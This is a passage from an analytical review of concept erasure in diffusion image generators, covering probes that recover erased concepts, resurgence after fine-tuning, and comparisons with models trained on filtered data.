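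A filtered model would also be informative, because filling a gap in an image draws on general skills. A model can learn how to continue a brick wall or a swirl of paint from images of other buildings and the work of other painters. In the striking inpainted *Starry Night*, the visible part of the canvas already contained Van Gogh's brushstrokes for the model to continue.

The completion probe gives similar help earlier in generation by having the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps before the erased model runs the rest. Models erased with UCE complete the concept in 42.7% of cases after 5 steps and 62.1% after 10, compared with 78.0% for an unerased model. The rates for gradient ascent are 1.1% and 3.2%. The early steps settle much of an image's layout, so the erased model starts from an image that the original model has already partly formed. Giving the same partly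 denoised images to a filtered model would show how much of the remaining work requires knowledge of churches.

For the NeurIPS version, Lu and colleagues added a probe that helps the model even more directly. They train a small classifier to recognise the concept in half-finished latents, and during generation the classifier pushes each latent towards the concept. An unsigned online summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives the result as 45.6% for UCE and 3.7% for gradient ascent, and as 75.6% for UCE when extra noise is also added. It lists as a limitation that a concept recovered by optimisation may come from the optimisation and not from the model. This is worth taking seriously because CLIP guidance drew facial expressions out of the filtered GLIDE model.

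### Adding noise

The noise probe is the hardest of these to explain away. It keeps the original prompt and adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the process covers more possible images than usual. Because random noise contains no information about churches, any church that appears must have come from the model's weights and the prompt.

The sampler affects these results more than is apparent from the main table. With the standard deterministic sampler, the three erased models that Lu and colleagues examined closely (ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE) draw the concept close to 0% of the time. An ordinary sampler with some randomness raises this to 13.0%, 20.4% and 16.9% respectively, and the probe's extra noise raises it to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. For UCE, the probe therefore adds about five percentage points to what the ordinary random sampler gives. Because the erasure depends on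 the sampler, it looks more like avoidance of the concept than loss of it.

Part of the gain may still be an artefact of selection. Lu and colleagues run the probe several times and keep the picture with the highest CLIP score for the concept. If there were seven runs, one for each noise strength they tried, and the selection always caught a success, a model with a 4.4% success rate per run would reach

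$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^7 \approx 27\%,$$

which is more than UCE's 21.9%. Successes probably cluster in a few easy concepts, which would make the true effect smaller. But the fair comparison is a plain prompt with the same number of tries and the same selection, and then a filtered model under identical rules.

They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a strictly positive probability of reappearing. The proof can't serve as evidence that knowledge survived, because its first assumption is that some latents in the erased model still carry a weak signal of the concept. The proof also uses the fact that a noisy process can reach regions a deterministic one avoids. That step doesn't need the assumption, but it also holds for a model trained without the concept. And a positive probability may be far too small to matter.

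In the preprint's tables, the only model besides the seven erased ones is unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The project page for the NeurIPS version describes more than 100,000 generated images and several new results, but no model trained without the concept. Such a control would also help with a question Lu and colleagues leave open, namely what an ideal eraser should do to neighbouring concepts, such as whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles like Edvard Munch's. One answer is that the eraser should match a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings, which would still imitate Munch's style as well as Munch's own paintings allow.

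### Starting from a picture of the concept

Another group of probes uses inversion. An image generator turns random starting noise, called a seed, into an image. Inversion takes an image and looks for a seed from which the model would produce it. The argument is that if an erased model can reproduce a photograph of a church from an ordinary seed, the concept of a church hasn't been erased.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tried this on nine erasers and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench. They measured how faithfully the erased model reproduced each picture and how probable the required seed was. For the seeds they compared pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with ordinary pictures from the COCO dataset, $R$:

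$$d(E,R) = \frac{\text{distance of } E\text{'s seeds from normal random noise}}{\text{distance of } R\text{'s seeds from normal random noise}}.$$

A value near 1 means that images of the erased concept are about as likely under the model as permitted images, and a high value means that erasure has made them much less likely. The highest value for any eraser was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many erasers had values close to the unedited model's. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that information about the concept persists and that full erasure may be intractable.

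Some of their own results suggest that inversion measures something more general than memory. Reproductions were better for smooth pictures, such as parachutes against the sky, than for churches and Van Gogh paintings, which have fine texture in their bricks and brushstrokes. This pattern would be expected if quality depended on how hard a picture is to redraw. They also found many different seeds for the same picture, some by starting from unrelated pictures, which makes it less surprising that a suitable seed exists for a church.

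The paper's definition avoids the problem in a way. A model remembers a concept if it can generate it, whether that ability comes from training images or from generalisation. Under this definition, even a model trained without the concept can "remember" it. The finding that erased models remember is therefore true, but it is compatible with complete removal by the retraining standard. Readers who take "memory" in the ordinary sense will draw a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports.

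*TINA* (2026) makes the same leap. It inverts pictures with an empty prompt so that defences aimed at text have nothing to act on, and its abstract claims that this method's success "proves" that current erasers merely obscure concepts. *TINA+* (August 2026) casts doubt on that inference, because it found that inversion with an empty prompt could produce recognisable pictures of the target even from an untrained diffusion model with random weights. The optimisation had found a path through the network that has little to do with how such models normally generate images. *TINA+* therefore treats regenerating the concept as insufficient evidence of retained knowledge, and accepts only paths consistent with the ordinary diffusion process.

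The network with random weights is the closest thing to the missing control among these studies, and it caught a serious false positive. But it is a much weaker control than a filtered model. It has not learned what walls or windows look like, so requiring a natural path is enough to rule it out. A filtered model already generates by natural paths, and it may be able to reach a church that way by combining parts of other buildings. Passing the stricter test therefore shows only that an erased model has more visual knowledge than an untrained network.

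### Audits of internal features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the network rather than look for a better input. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original model only. This second network learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, some of which correspond to recognisable things. They compare prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", to find the features that respond to the concept, then pick those that weaken after erasure. As the erased model generates an image, they add the original model's values for these features to its activity, keeping the weights, prompt and starting noise unchanged.

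The control adds the same values to an equal number of other, randomly chosen features, to check whether disturbing the network is enough to bring the concept back. With UCE, the detector finds the erased concept in 76% of cat pictures and every bicycle picture after the intervention, but in none of either with the random features. With ESD-u, recovery is 100% for bicycles but 10% for cats. Monet's style doesn't return under any of the six erasers.

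These figures come from an exploratory comparison in which Shi and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the network's blocks and reported the stronger result, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. Random features sometimes restored the concept too. For bicycles erased with SDErasure, they did so 44% of the time, against 81% for the chosen features, so almost any disturbance was enough to undo much of the suppression in that case. Some "recovered" pictures show only textures or parts of the concept.

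The failures are also hard to classify, because a style that doesn't return may have been destroyed or may just not respond to the intervention. With ESD-x, Seurat's style returned in 94% of pictures and Van Gogh's in 12%. It seems more likely that the intervention suits some concepts better than others than that the same edit to the same layers destroyed one style and merely avoided the other. Shi and colleagues themselves say a negative result applies only to the direction and strength they tested.

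They are also unusually careful about positive results. Both the feature dictionary and the added values carry information about the target from the original model. One possible explanation they list is that the erased model synthesizes the concept from this information. The random control can't rule that out because it shows only that the cat features matter, which would be true in any network that can turn cat features into a cat.

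Even a filtered model would be an imperfect control here. Separately trained networks organise their internal features differently, so a direction copied from the full model might mean nothing in the filtered one. If the intervention failed, one couldn't tell whether the filtered model lacked the knowledge or stored it elsewhere. Starting both models from the same weights and showing them the data in the same order, as Creţu and colleagues do, might keep the features better aligned, but one would have to check this on concepts both models know.

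### Training against the audit

One argument that erased models retain knowledge needs no probe. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, point out that many erasers change mainly the text encoder or the key and value projections, the parts of the cross-attention layers that read the prompt. These projections hold 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL. If an edit changes nothing else in the U-Net, the other weights stay as they were after the original training, which included church pictures. Such a model fails the retraining standard because the removed images still shape most of its weights. This doesn't show whether those weights can draw a church better than those of a model trained on filtered data.

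Deng and colleagues use an audit from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which gives the erased model a partly denoised latent that already carries the concept and scores how well the model completes it. Erasers designed to resist adversarial prompts still completed erased concepts such as golf balls, which Deng and colleagues take to mean that the visual features remain in the model. As with Lu and colleagues' completion probe, though, the latent already contains much of a golf ball. Deng and colleagues compare erasers with one another and do not appear to include a model trained without golf balls.

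The eraser AVCE goes further than other auditing work by using the audit's signal in its own training. Its reported attack success rate is 4.92 times lower, and its audit score 3.84 times better, than those of the strongest competing method. Training on the audit makes the lack of a never-trained control a practical problem, because nobody knows what score to aim for. A model that has never seen a golf ball but has seen plenty of white spheres and dimpled surfaces would probably complete a half-drawn golf ball quite well. If so, an eraser that pushes the score to zero has to learn to spoil a completion that a never-trained model would get right, and it risks spoiling images of eggs and table-tennis balls too.

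## Relearning by fine-tuning: erased models and a model that never saw a painting

Unlike the probes described so far, fine-tuning changes the erased model's weights. People who download a generator routinely fine-tune it to add a product, a character or a drawing style. When they fine-tune an erased model, the erased concept often comes back, sometimes even when none of the new images show it. Researchers usually take this, too, as evidence that the model retained knowledge of the concept. But a model trained only on photographs learned to imitate painters from about twenty pictures each, so relearning a concept from a few images may not show that the model had retained it.

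### Concept resurgence

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this effect concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each erased model on images from the same domain as the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. They chose the images at random to imitate a developer making an ordinary update, rather than looking for images likely to undo the erasure.

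Four of the erasers are new here. SDD, much like ESD, trains the model to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt, and EraseDiff does something similar by solving two nested optimisation problems. SHS, like SalUn, finds the weights that matter most to the concept and fine-tunes them. MACE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, as UCE does, and also uses some fine-tuning.

The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in which a detector recognised the erased celebrity or object. The objects were automobiles, ships and birds, all erased together.

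| Eraser | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

After fine-tuning, EraseDiff and ESD lost nearly all their effect on objects. SalUn had barely erased the objects, so little could come back. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe MACE as showing modest resurgence on all four of their tasks, but its figure for objects fell slightly. On the other two tasks, Iron Man returned in 10% to 37% of pictures for every eraser except UCE, and violent or hateful content was hard to erase at all. With MACE and ten erased celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause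 resurgence.

Some fine-tuned models also drew an erased object when prompted for a permitted one. For example, one drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane. This failure occurred with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD on at least one of the object tasks, but not with the other three erasers.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, report the same instability and controlled the content of the fine-tuning images more carefully. To test a model that had unlearned golf balls, they had a language model list ten related things, from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each with a newer version of Stable Diffusion, instructing it to leave out golf balls where they were likely to appear, and used a classifier to discard any picture that still had one. They then fine-tuned the erased model on the ten sets in turn. According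 to the paper's supplement, the rate at which a classifier found golf balls rose from 0% to 54% for ESD and from 0% to 46% for SalUn, but only from 1% to 11% for UCE. For another eraser, Receler, the rate stayed at 4% for golf balls but rose from 0% to 61% for nudity.

### What the new images could have taught

Resurgence shows that a model retained a concept only if the fine-tuning images could not have taught that concept to a model that had never seen it. Pictures of other celebrities don't show Andrew Garfield's face, so a filtered model fine-tuned on them could draw him only by chance. The detector recognises 95% of the pictures from a fine-tuned ESD model as the celebrity in the prompt, so the faces must have been in the weights already. This is better evidence of retention than any of the probes in the previous section, because the fine-tuning adds no information about the target.

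The argument is weaker for objects, since a model trained on trucks has already learned much of what automobiles look like. It is weaker still for George and colleagues' test of Van Gogh's style. The fine-tuning sets included Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism, Fauvism and "Vivid and Expressive Landscape", all generated by a model that had presumably learned from his paintings. The test prompts also describe what his paintings look like, as in "Wheat field under swirling skies". A model trained without Van Gogh might well produce images that a classifier accepts as his if it were fine-tuned on those pictures and given those prompts. ESD's rise from 8% to 44% on this test is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a filtered model would have scored.

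Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of resurgence, using a simplified model whose noise prediction is a matrix $W$ applied to the noisy image. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of directions in image space that belong to the erased concept, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of directions in which the fine-tuning images push the weights. They assume that erasure has succeeded completely, so that $W$ has no component in $\mathcal{C}$. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls inside $\mathcal{C}$ then satisfies

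$$\|P_{\mathcal C}(\nabla_W \mathcal L_t)\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal S,\mathcal C)},$$

where $P_{\mathcal C}$ projects onto the concept's directions, $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original image left at noise level $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two sets. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. A second bound says that the resulting change in the weights can be large in directions where the data vary little.

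The proof can't settle whether a model kept the concept, because it assumes the model kept nothing. The same bound applies to any weights that meet this assumption, whatever images produced them. The bound also concerns how far the weights move in the concept's directions, which is not the same as recovering a particular face. The proof defines $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S}$, which is positive only if no direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$. If the two overlap only partially, $\gamma$ can be zero, and the bound then gives no information.

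A simpler explanation fits the celebrity results better. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, according to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about language models. The structure behind the capability stays in place, and reconnecting it is the easiest thing for fine-tuning to do. Work on image classifiers supports this. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, the classifiers' accuracy on deliberately forgotten images was about 50% after unlearning, and fine-tuning on only the retained images brought it back to nearly 100%. The unlearning methods that resisted this best ended up furthest from the original weights. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent success of unlearning to a mismatch between a classifier's last-layer features and the final step that turns them into a label.

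A model can pass the resurgence test and still keep the concept. UCE models show little resurgence under unrelated fine-tuning, but Lu and colleagues' embedding search recovered the concept from them more often than from any others. The two results are compatible if UCE only redirects the concept's name. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that it maps a celebrity's name straight to something general like "a person", and fine-tuning on pictures of other people would not push the model to change that mapping.

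### Relearning from pictures of the concept

Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept itself brings it back much more reliably. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts erased with UCE and ESD return in high quality after light fine-tuning, and concludes that the edits leave the deeper representations intact. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tracks the recovery over time in six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using pictures in Van Gogh's style generated by the original model. The fine-tuning kept the erased models' weights frozen and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to some of the network's layers.

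The test measured the share of pictures in which a detector found no trace of Van Gogh's style. For CeFlune, the eraser that the paper proposes, this share fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 fine-tuning steps and to 0% after 100. After 100 steps, it was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its erasure, with the share falling from 92% to 72.5%. The paper suggests that being able to restore a concept easily could be useful, since the requirement to erase it may change.

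Other researchers treat the easy return of erased concepts as a defect to fix. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to prevent models from relearning what they have unlearned, *GIFT* (2025) to protect them from malicious fine-tuning, and *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) to make unlearning permanent. Relearning is hard to prevent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an erasure method meant to make relearning as slow as possible, but its theory is based on plain gradient descent. People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion generally use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Under Adam, the new method was about as easy to reverse as the existing ones.

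These results have no obvious pass mark, because even a filtered model can learn a new subject from a few pictures. Setting a pass mark requires fine-tuning a filtered model for comparison.

### A generator trained on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, built such a model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, to find out whether a generator needs to have seen paintings before it can learn a painter's style. Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, had already made painting-like pictures with models trained only on photographs, but those models invented their own styles instead of imitating anyone's.

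Ren and colleagues started from a collection of about ten million photographs with machine-written captions. They first removed every image whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch", "logo" or "cubism", which took out 4.7% of the data. Then they used CLIP to score how similar each image was to a list of art terms and removed the high-scoring images, another 16.7%. They set the thresholds by looking at examples, and made them strict enough to exclude a photograph of a man painting. About 9.11 million images remained.

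One of the researchers checked 10,000 images by hand before and after filtering. The number showing some kind of art fell from 315 to 71. Most of the 71 were sculptures and logos, and none were paintings. By the same reckoning as for GLIDE's filter, up to about 0.03% of the dataset, or roughly 2,700 images, could still be paintings. By contrast, Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data included more than 191 million images containing art.

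They also replaced the two components that filtering usually leaves unchanged, the autoencoder and the text encoder. They trained their own autoencoder on filtered photographs. In place of the CLIP text encoder, whose vector for "Van Gogh" may carry some information about what his paintings look like, they used BERT, a language model trained only on text, though that text may have mentioned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers in thick strokes. The U-Net, autoencoder and text encoder were therefore trained on no images of art, except any that the filter missed.

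Teaching the model a style took between 9 and 50 paintings per artist, 22 on average, for 17 artists. Ren and colleagues gave each painting a caption describing its content and added the phrase "in the style of V* art", where V* stands for a made-up word. They then trained a LoRA adapter with weights $\theta'$ on a sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal L = \|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C^*, t)-\epsilon\|^2 + w\,\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t, C, t)-\epsilon_\theta(X_t, C, t)\|^2 .$$

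The first term is ordinary diffusion training on the paintings, with the full caption $C^*$. The second uses the caption $C$ without the added phrase, and penalises the adapted model for departing from the original model's predictions. This ties the style to the made-up word and keeps it out of everything else. Adding the second term raised the average score on an automatic measure of style similarity from 0.14 to 0.29.

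For the user study, Ren and colleagues recruited 88 people online and kept the 42 who passed a reliability check. Participants saw three works by an artist and chose which of two pictures better matched the style. They chose the adapted photograph model's picture 76.2% of the time when the other came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. When the other was a real painting, they chose the adapted model's picture 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1%. The adapted model also had a higher automatic style score, 0.34 to 0.22, but followed the content of the prompt slightly less well.

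That baseline favors the photograph model, which had just trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only his name. A fairer comparison gives Stable Diffusion the same paintings and the same kind of adapter. Ren and colleagues made that comparison on a related task, restyling existing photographs, and participants rated the two models about equally. So 191 million art images gave Stable Diffusion no clear advantage once both models had trained on about two dozen works by the artist.

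Prior exposure to art did help StyleAligned, a method that does no training. It makes the generator share attention with a reference picture while drawing a new one. It scored 0.47 for style with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph model. Participants preferred the Stable Diffusion version to the adapted photograph model about two times in three. The photograph model could learn a style when training changed its weights, but it could not copy one from a reference picture.

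The same holds for textual inversion, the embedding search that Lu and colleagues used on erased models. When Ren and colleagues ran it with their Van Gogh paintings, the photograph model failed to produce the style, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded. Lu and colleagues' table lacks this kind of control, and the result suggests that a successful embedding search is some evidence of what a model has seen. But the comparison covers only one painter, gives example pictures instead of success rates, and uses two models with different text encoders. Most of Lu and colleagues' concepts were also objects, which a model might assemble from familiar shapes more easily than it could a painter's brushwork. Experiments that filter out synthetic shapes or images of children test that possibility more directly.

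Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by a living painter, Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He thought the compositions were weak but said that people who knew his work would recognise the pictures as his. Keeping artists' work out of the original training set doesn't protect their style if anyone with a dozen images can add it afterwards.

### Measuring the relearning gap

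Since a filtered model can learn a style from a few paintings, the return of a style in an erased model proves little without the comparison of relearning effort described earlier. To make that comparison exact, let $r_M(n)$ be the share of pictures judged to show the concept after model $M$ has had $n$ steps of fine-tuning, and choose a threshold $\tau$, say 50%. The relearning cost is the first $n$ at which the model reaches the threshold,

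$$N_M(\tau) = \min\{n : r_M(n) \ge \tau\},$$

and the relearning gap is the ratio

$$G(\tau) = \frac{N_{\text{filtered}}(\tau)}{N_{\text{erased}}(\tau)} .$$

A gap well above 1 means that the erased model learns the concept more easily than a model that has never seen it, which must be due to its earlier training. A gap near 1 means that the two models learn it about equally easily. A gap below 1 means that the edit has made the concept harder for the erased model to learn than it is for the other model.

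In an example with invented numbers, someone fine-tunes a filtered model and three erased models on the same twenty paintings, then measures what percentage of each model's images show the style.

| Steps (invented data) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 2 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Eraser A | 0 | 52 | 80 | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| Eraser B | 0 | 3 | 10 | 28 | 53 | 84 |
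| Eraser C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

The filtered model needs 400 steps to reach the 50% threshold. Eraser A needs 50, so its gap is 8, and it had clearly kept the style. Eraser B also needs 400, so its gap is 1. Eraser C doesn't reach the threshold in 800 steps, so its gap is below 0.5. At step 800, the style has returned in 93% of pictures for A and 84% for B. A researcher who saw only those figures, without the row for the filtered model, would probably conclude that both erasers had merely hidden the style, which would be wrong for B. Eraser C might suit a developer who is about to publish the weights, but it has overshot by the retraining standard, and it may also have damaged the model's ability to learn neighbouring styles.

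One would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times, since the amount needed to relearn the concept will vary between runs. The gap between models also depends on the threshold, the fine-tuning images and the optimiser, as the results with Adam show, so these must be the same for every model.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned both a filtered image generator and an erased one from the same setup. Suriyakumar and colleagues and George and colleagues compare erased models before and after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues fine-tune a filtered model and the full Stable Diffusion, but no erased model. Rajan and colleagues' setup would suit the experiment. Besides their safe-only reference, they train a model that sorts what it learns into safe, unsafe and shared modules so that a developer can remove the unsafe one. Fine-tuning the reference and the model without its unsafe module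 on the removed concept would show how much of that concept remains in the shared module.

Combining two of the studies above gives a rough estimate of the gap. Ren and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with five images per step, so the adapter processed 5,000 images, counting repeats. The Van Gogh test on CeFlune used 100 steps with one image each, and most of the erased models had recovered the style by then. Taken at face value, that is a gap of about fifty. But Ren and colleagues were aiming for good pictures and did not report how early the style appeared, so their model may have needed far fewer images. Their model also had to attach the style to a made-up word, while the erased models could use whatever their text encoders still associated with the painter's name. And the erased models trained on pictures from the original Stable Diffusion, which are probably easier for its edited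 copies to learn than scans of real paintings. The estimate is not a measurement, but it makes it plausible that the gap is well above 1 for most current erasers.

### Language models, where filtering held up better

The missing experiment has been done for language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and for some of the data a small classifier then selected which of these to remove. The strongest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of words, so the filtered ones are matched references.

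They compared the filtered models with copies of the full model that they had treated after training. The main treatment, circuit breaking, is a relative of concept erasure that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. In ordinary use, the two approaches were about equally good at keeping the model from answering test questions on the topic. But the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the models treated after training.

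All the models were also fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous topic did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This tests concept resurgence with a control that was never trained on the topic. Unrelated training revived a suppressed ability but did not create a new one, which supports reading the celebrity results as evidence of retained knowledge.

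Filtering protected the models only against fine-tuning and clever prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer well. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The models were also small, and the full model only had to score 50% on a four-way multiple-choice test to count as trained enough, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a commercial system.

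Image generators would probably not resist fine-tuning as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did, mainly because a painter's style involves less to learn. Each of his paintings shows almost all of it, so twenty paintings repeat much the same information, and the model trained on photographs had already learned about colour, outline and texture. The biology test covers many separate facts, and a document on one virus doesn't help with a question about another. The filtered models still resisted after fine-tuning on data from 24,453 documents. The standard of success also differs, since a picture only has to look enough like a Van Gogh, while a nearly correct answer to a factual question is wrong.

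The filtered language models used a passage in the prompt but resisted fine-tuning, whereas the filtered photograph model learned readily from fine-tuning but did badly when StyleAligned gave it a reference picture. This difference may come more from the architectures than from filtering, because language models learn during training to continue from the text they have just read, and Stable Diffusion gets no comparable practice with reference images.

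If the amount to learn is what matters, the contrast should depend on the concept, not on whether the model produces words or pictures. A language model trained without any sonnets might learn the form from a few dozen. An image generator trained without pictures of a thousand particular people should need photographs of each of them, because learning ten of the faces would not teach it the other 990. An erased model given photographs of ten of those people might recover many of the rest, as Suriyakumar and colleagues' models did with celebrities who were not in the fine-tuning data. A filtered model should therefore have its greatest advantage over an erased one when the filter removes a large set of unrelated items, and its smallest when the filter removes a single painter's style.

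## ImageNet and CC12M with concepts withheld: filtered and erased models side by side

An October 2026 preprint by Rajan and colleagues put a full model, a filtered model and erased copies of the full model through the same test on ImageNet, a research collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Of the experiments so far, only Fan and colleagues had done this, in a small CIFAR-10 table. The preprint also compared full and filtered models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images. The filtered model is a hard standard to meet for suppression, but an easy one for image quality because withholding so much data made its images worse.

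### A model that has seen only dogs

In the main ImageNet experiment, the filtered model trains on 131 classes, which cover dog breeds, wild relatives such as foxes, and the hyena and dogsled classes. The other 869 classes, from garbage trucks to ladybirds, are harmless but stand in for unsafe content. Failures are easy to spot because a truck looks nothing like a dog. Withholding these classes removes about 87% of the data, far more than any developer would filter out.

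ImageNet has class labels but no captions, so Rajan and colleagues had a language model describe each photograph in about forty words. They trained a U-Net of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 design from random weights, with the usual frozen CLIP text encoder and autoencoder. They repeated the experiment with MMJiT, a newer transformer-based generator with a different frozen text encoder.

The filtered model is a matched reference, with two reservations. Rajan and colleagues do not report the number of training steps, so it is unclear how they allowed for the smaller filtered dataset. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a picture labelled "beagle" stays in the filtered data even if it also shows a sofa or a tennis ball, both withheld classes.

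The test used ten prompts per class, each asking for the object against a plain background so that the surroundings couldn't hint at the class. A separate classifier then labeled the images. The full U-Net drew the requested class for 67% of the prompts that named a withheld class, and the filtered one for 2%, or roughly 170 of 8,690 images. Some of these may come from the sofas and tennis balls in dog photographs, and others from classifier errors. The filtered MMJiT model scored 0%, so a filtered model's score depends on the network as well as the data.

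Fifteen further prompts per class described the object without naming it. With these, the full U-Net succeeded 32.3% of the time and the filtered one 2.8%.

### How much of the gap the erasers close

Rajan and colleagues started four suppression methods from the full U-Net and compared them on the same classes. One way to use the filtered model as a yardstick is to ask how much of the distance from full to filtered each method covers:

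$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{erased}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{filtered}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which a model draws withheld classes. For UCE this is $(0.67-0.07)/(0.67-0.02) = 0.92$. The shares in the table are arithmetic on the published rates, which have only two decimals.

The table also shows recall, a measure of variety. Recall is the share of real photographs of withheld classes that resemble an image the model generated, judged by a network's internal features. The last column shows how often the models generated the dog classes correctly.

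| Model | Withheld classes drawn | Share of gap closed | Recall on withheld classes | Share of gap closed, by recall | Kept classes drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Filtered | 0.02 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.80 |
| UCE | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SPEED | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| SAFREE | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| ScaPre | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

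UCE is close to the filtered model by this measure, but its 7% is still about three and a half times the filtered model's 2%. A developer who counts offending pictures would therefore see a larger difference than "92% of the gap" suggests.

Every method is further from the filtered model on recall than on the classifier's count. SAFREE closes 60% of the gap on the classifier's count but 17% on recall, so its pictures seldom show the requested object but still cover most of the visual range of the withheld photographs. Some of that range is background and texture, which the method was not meant to remove, so I trust the classifier's count more as a measure of suppression. Recall is more useful for showing that an erased model is still a different kind of model from one trained only on dogs.

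### Why 869 classes are hard to erase

UCE, SPEED and ScaPre all calculate new values for the cross-attention weights that read the prompt. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out the calculation for UCE. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the original weight matrix, $E$ the text vectors of the concepts to erase and $P$ those to preserve. Each erased concept $c_i$ gets a substitute $c_i^*$, such as "art" for a particular painter, and the new matrix $W$ minimises

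$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum makes the erased name produce the substitute's output, and the second keeps the other outputs from changing. A formula gives the minimum directly, so the edit takes less than a minute.

In their own test, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased increasing numbers of painters while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. Quality on ordinary captions hardly changed up to 100 painters, with an FID of 15.09 against 14.49 for the original model. FID then rose to 72.40 at 500 painters and 85.48 at 1,000. Rajan and colleagues' task is well beyond the point where the method broke down.

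SPEED and ScaPre are designed to erase many concepts with less damage to the rest. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows only changes that leave the preserved concepts' outputs exactly as they were. After it was used to erase 100 celebrities, a detector still recognised about 6% of the erased faces and 85.5% of the others. After erasure with UCE, the detector recognised none of the erased faces but only 20.9% of the others. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes ScaPre, which damps the directions where many target concepts overlap and concentrates the edit on the parts of the matrix that best distinguish target prompts from neutral ones. After ScaPre erased 50 ImageNet classes, a classifier recognised 3.9% of the requested objects, down from 87.7%. UCE again reached 0.0%, but its images matched ordinary captions far less well.

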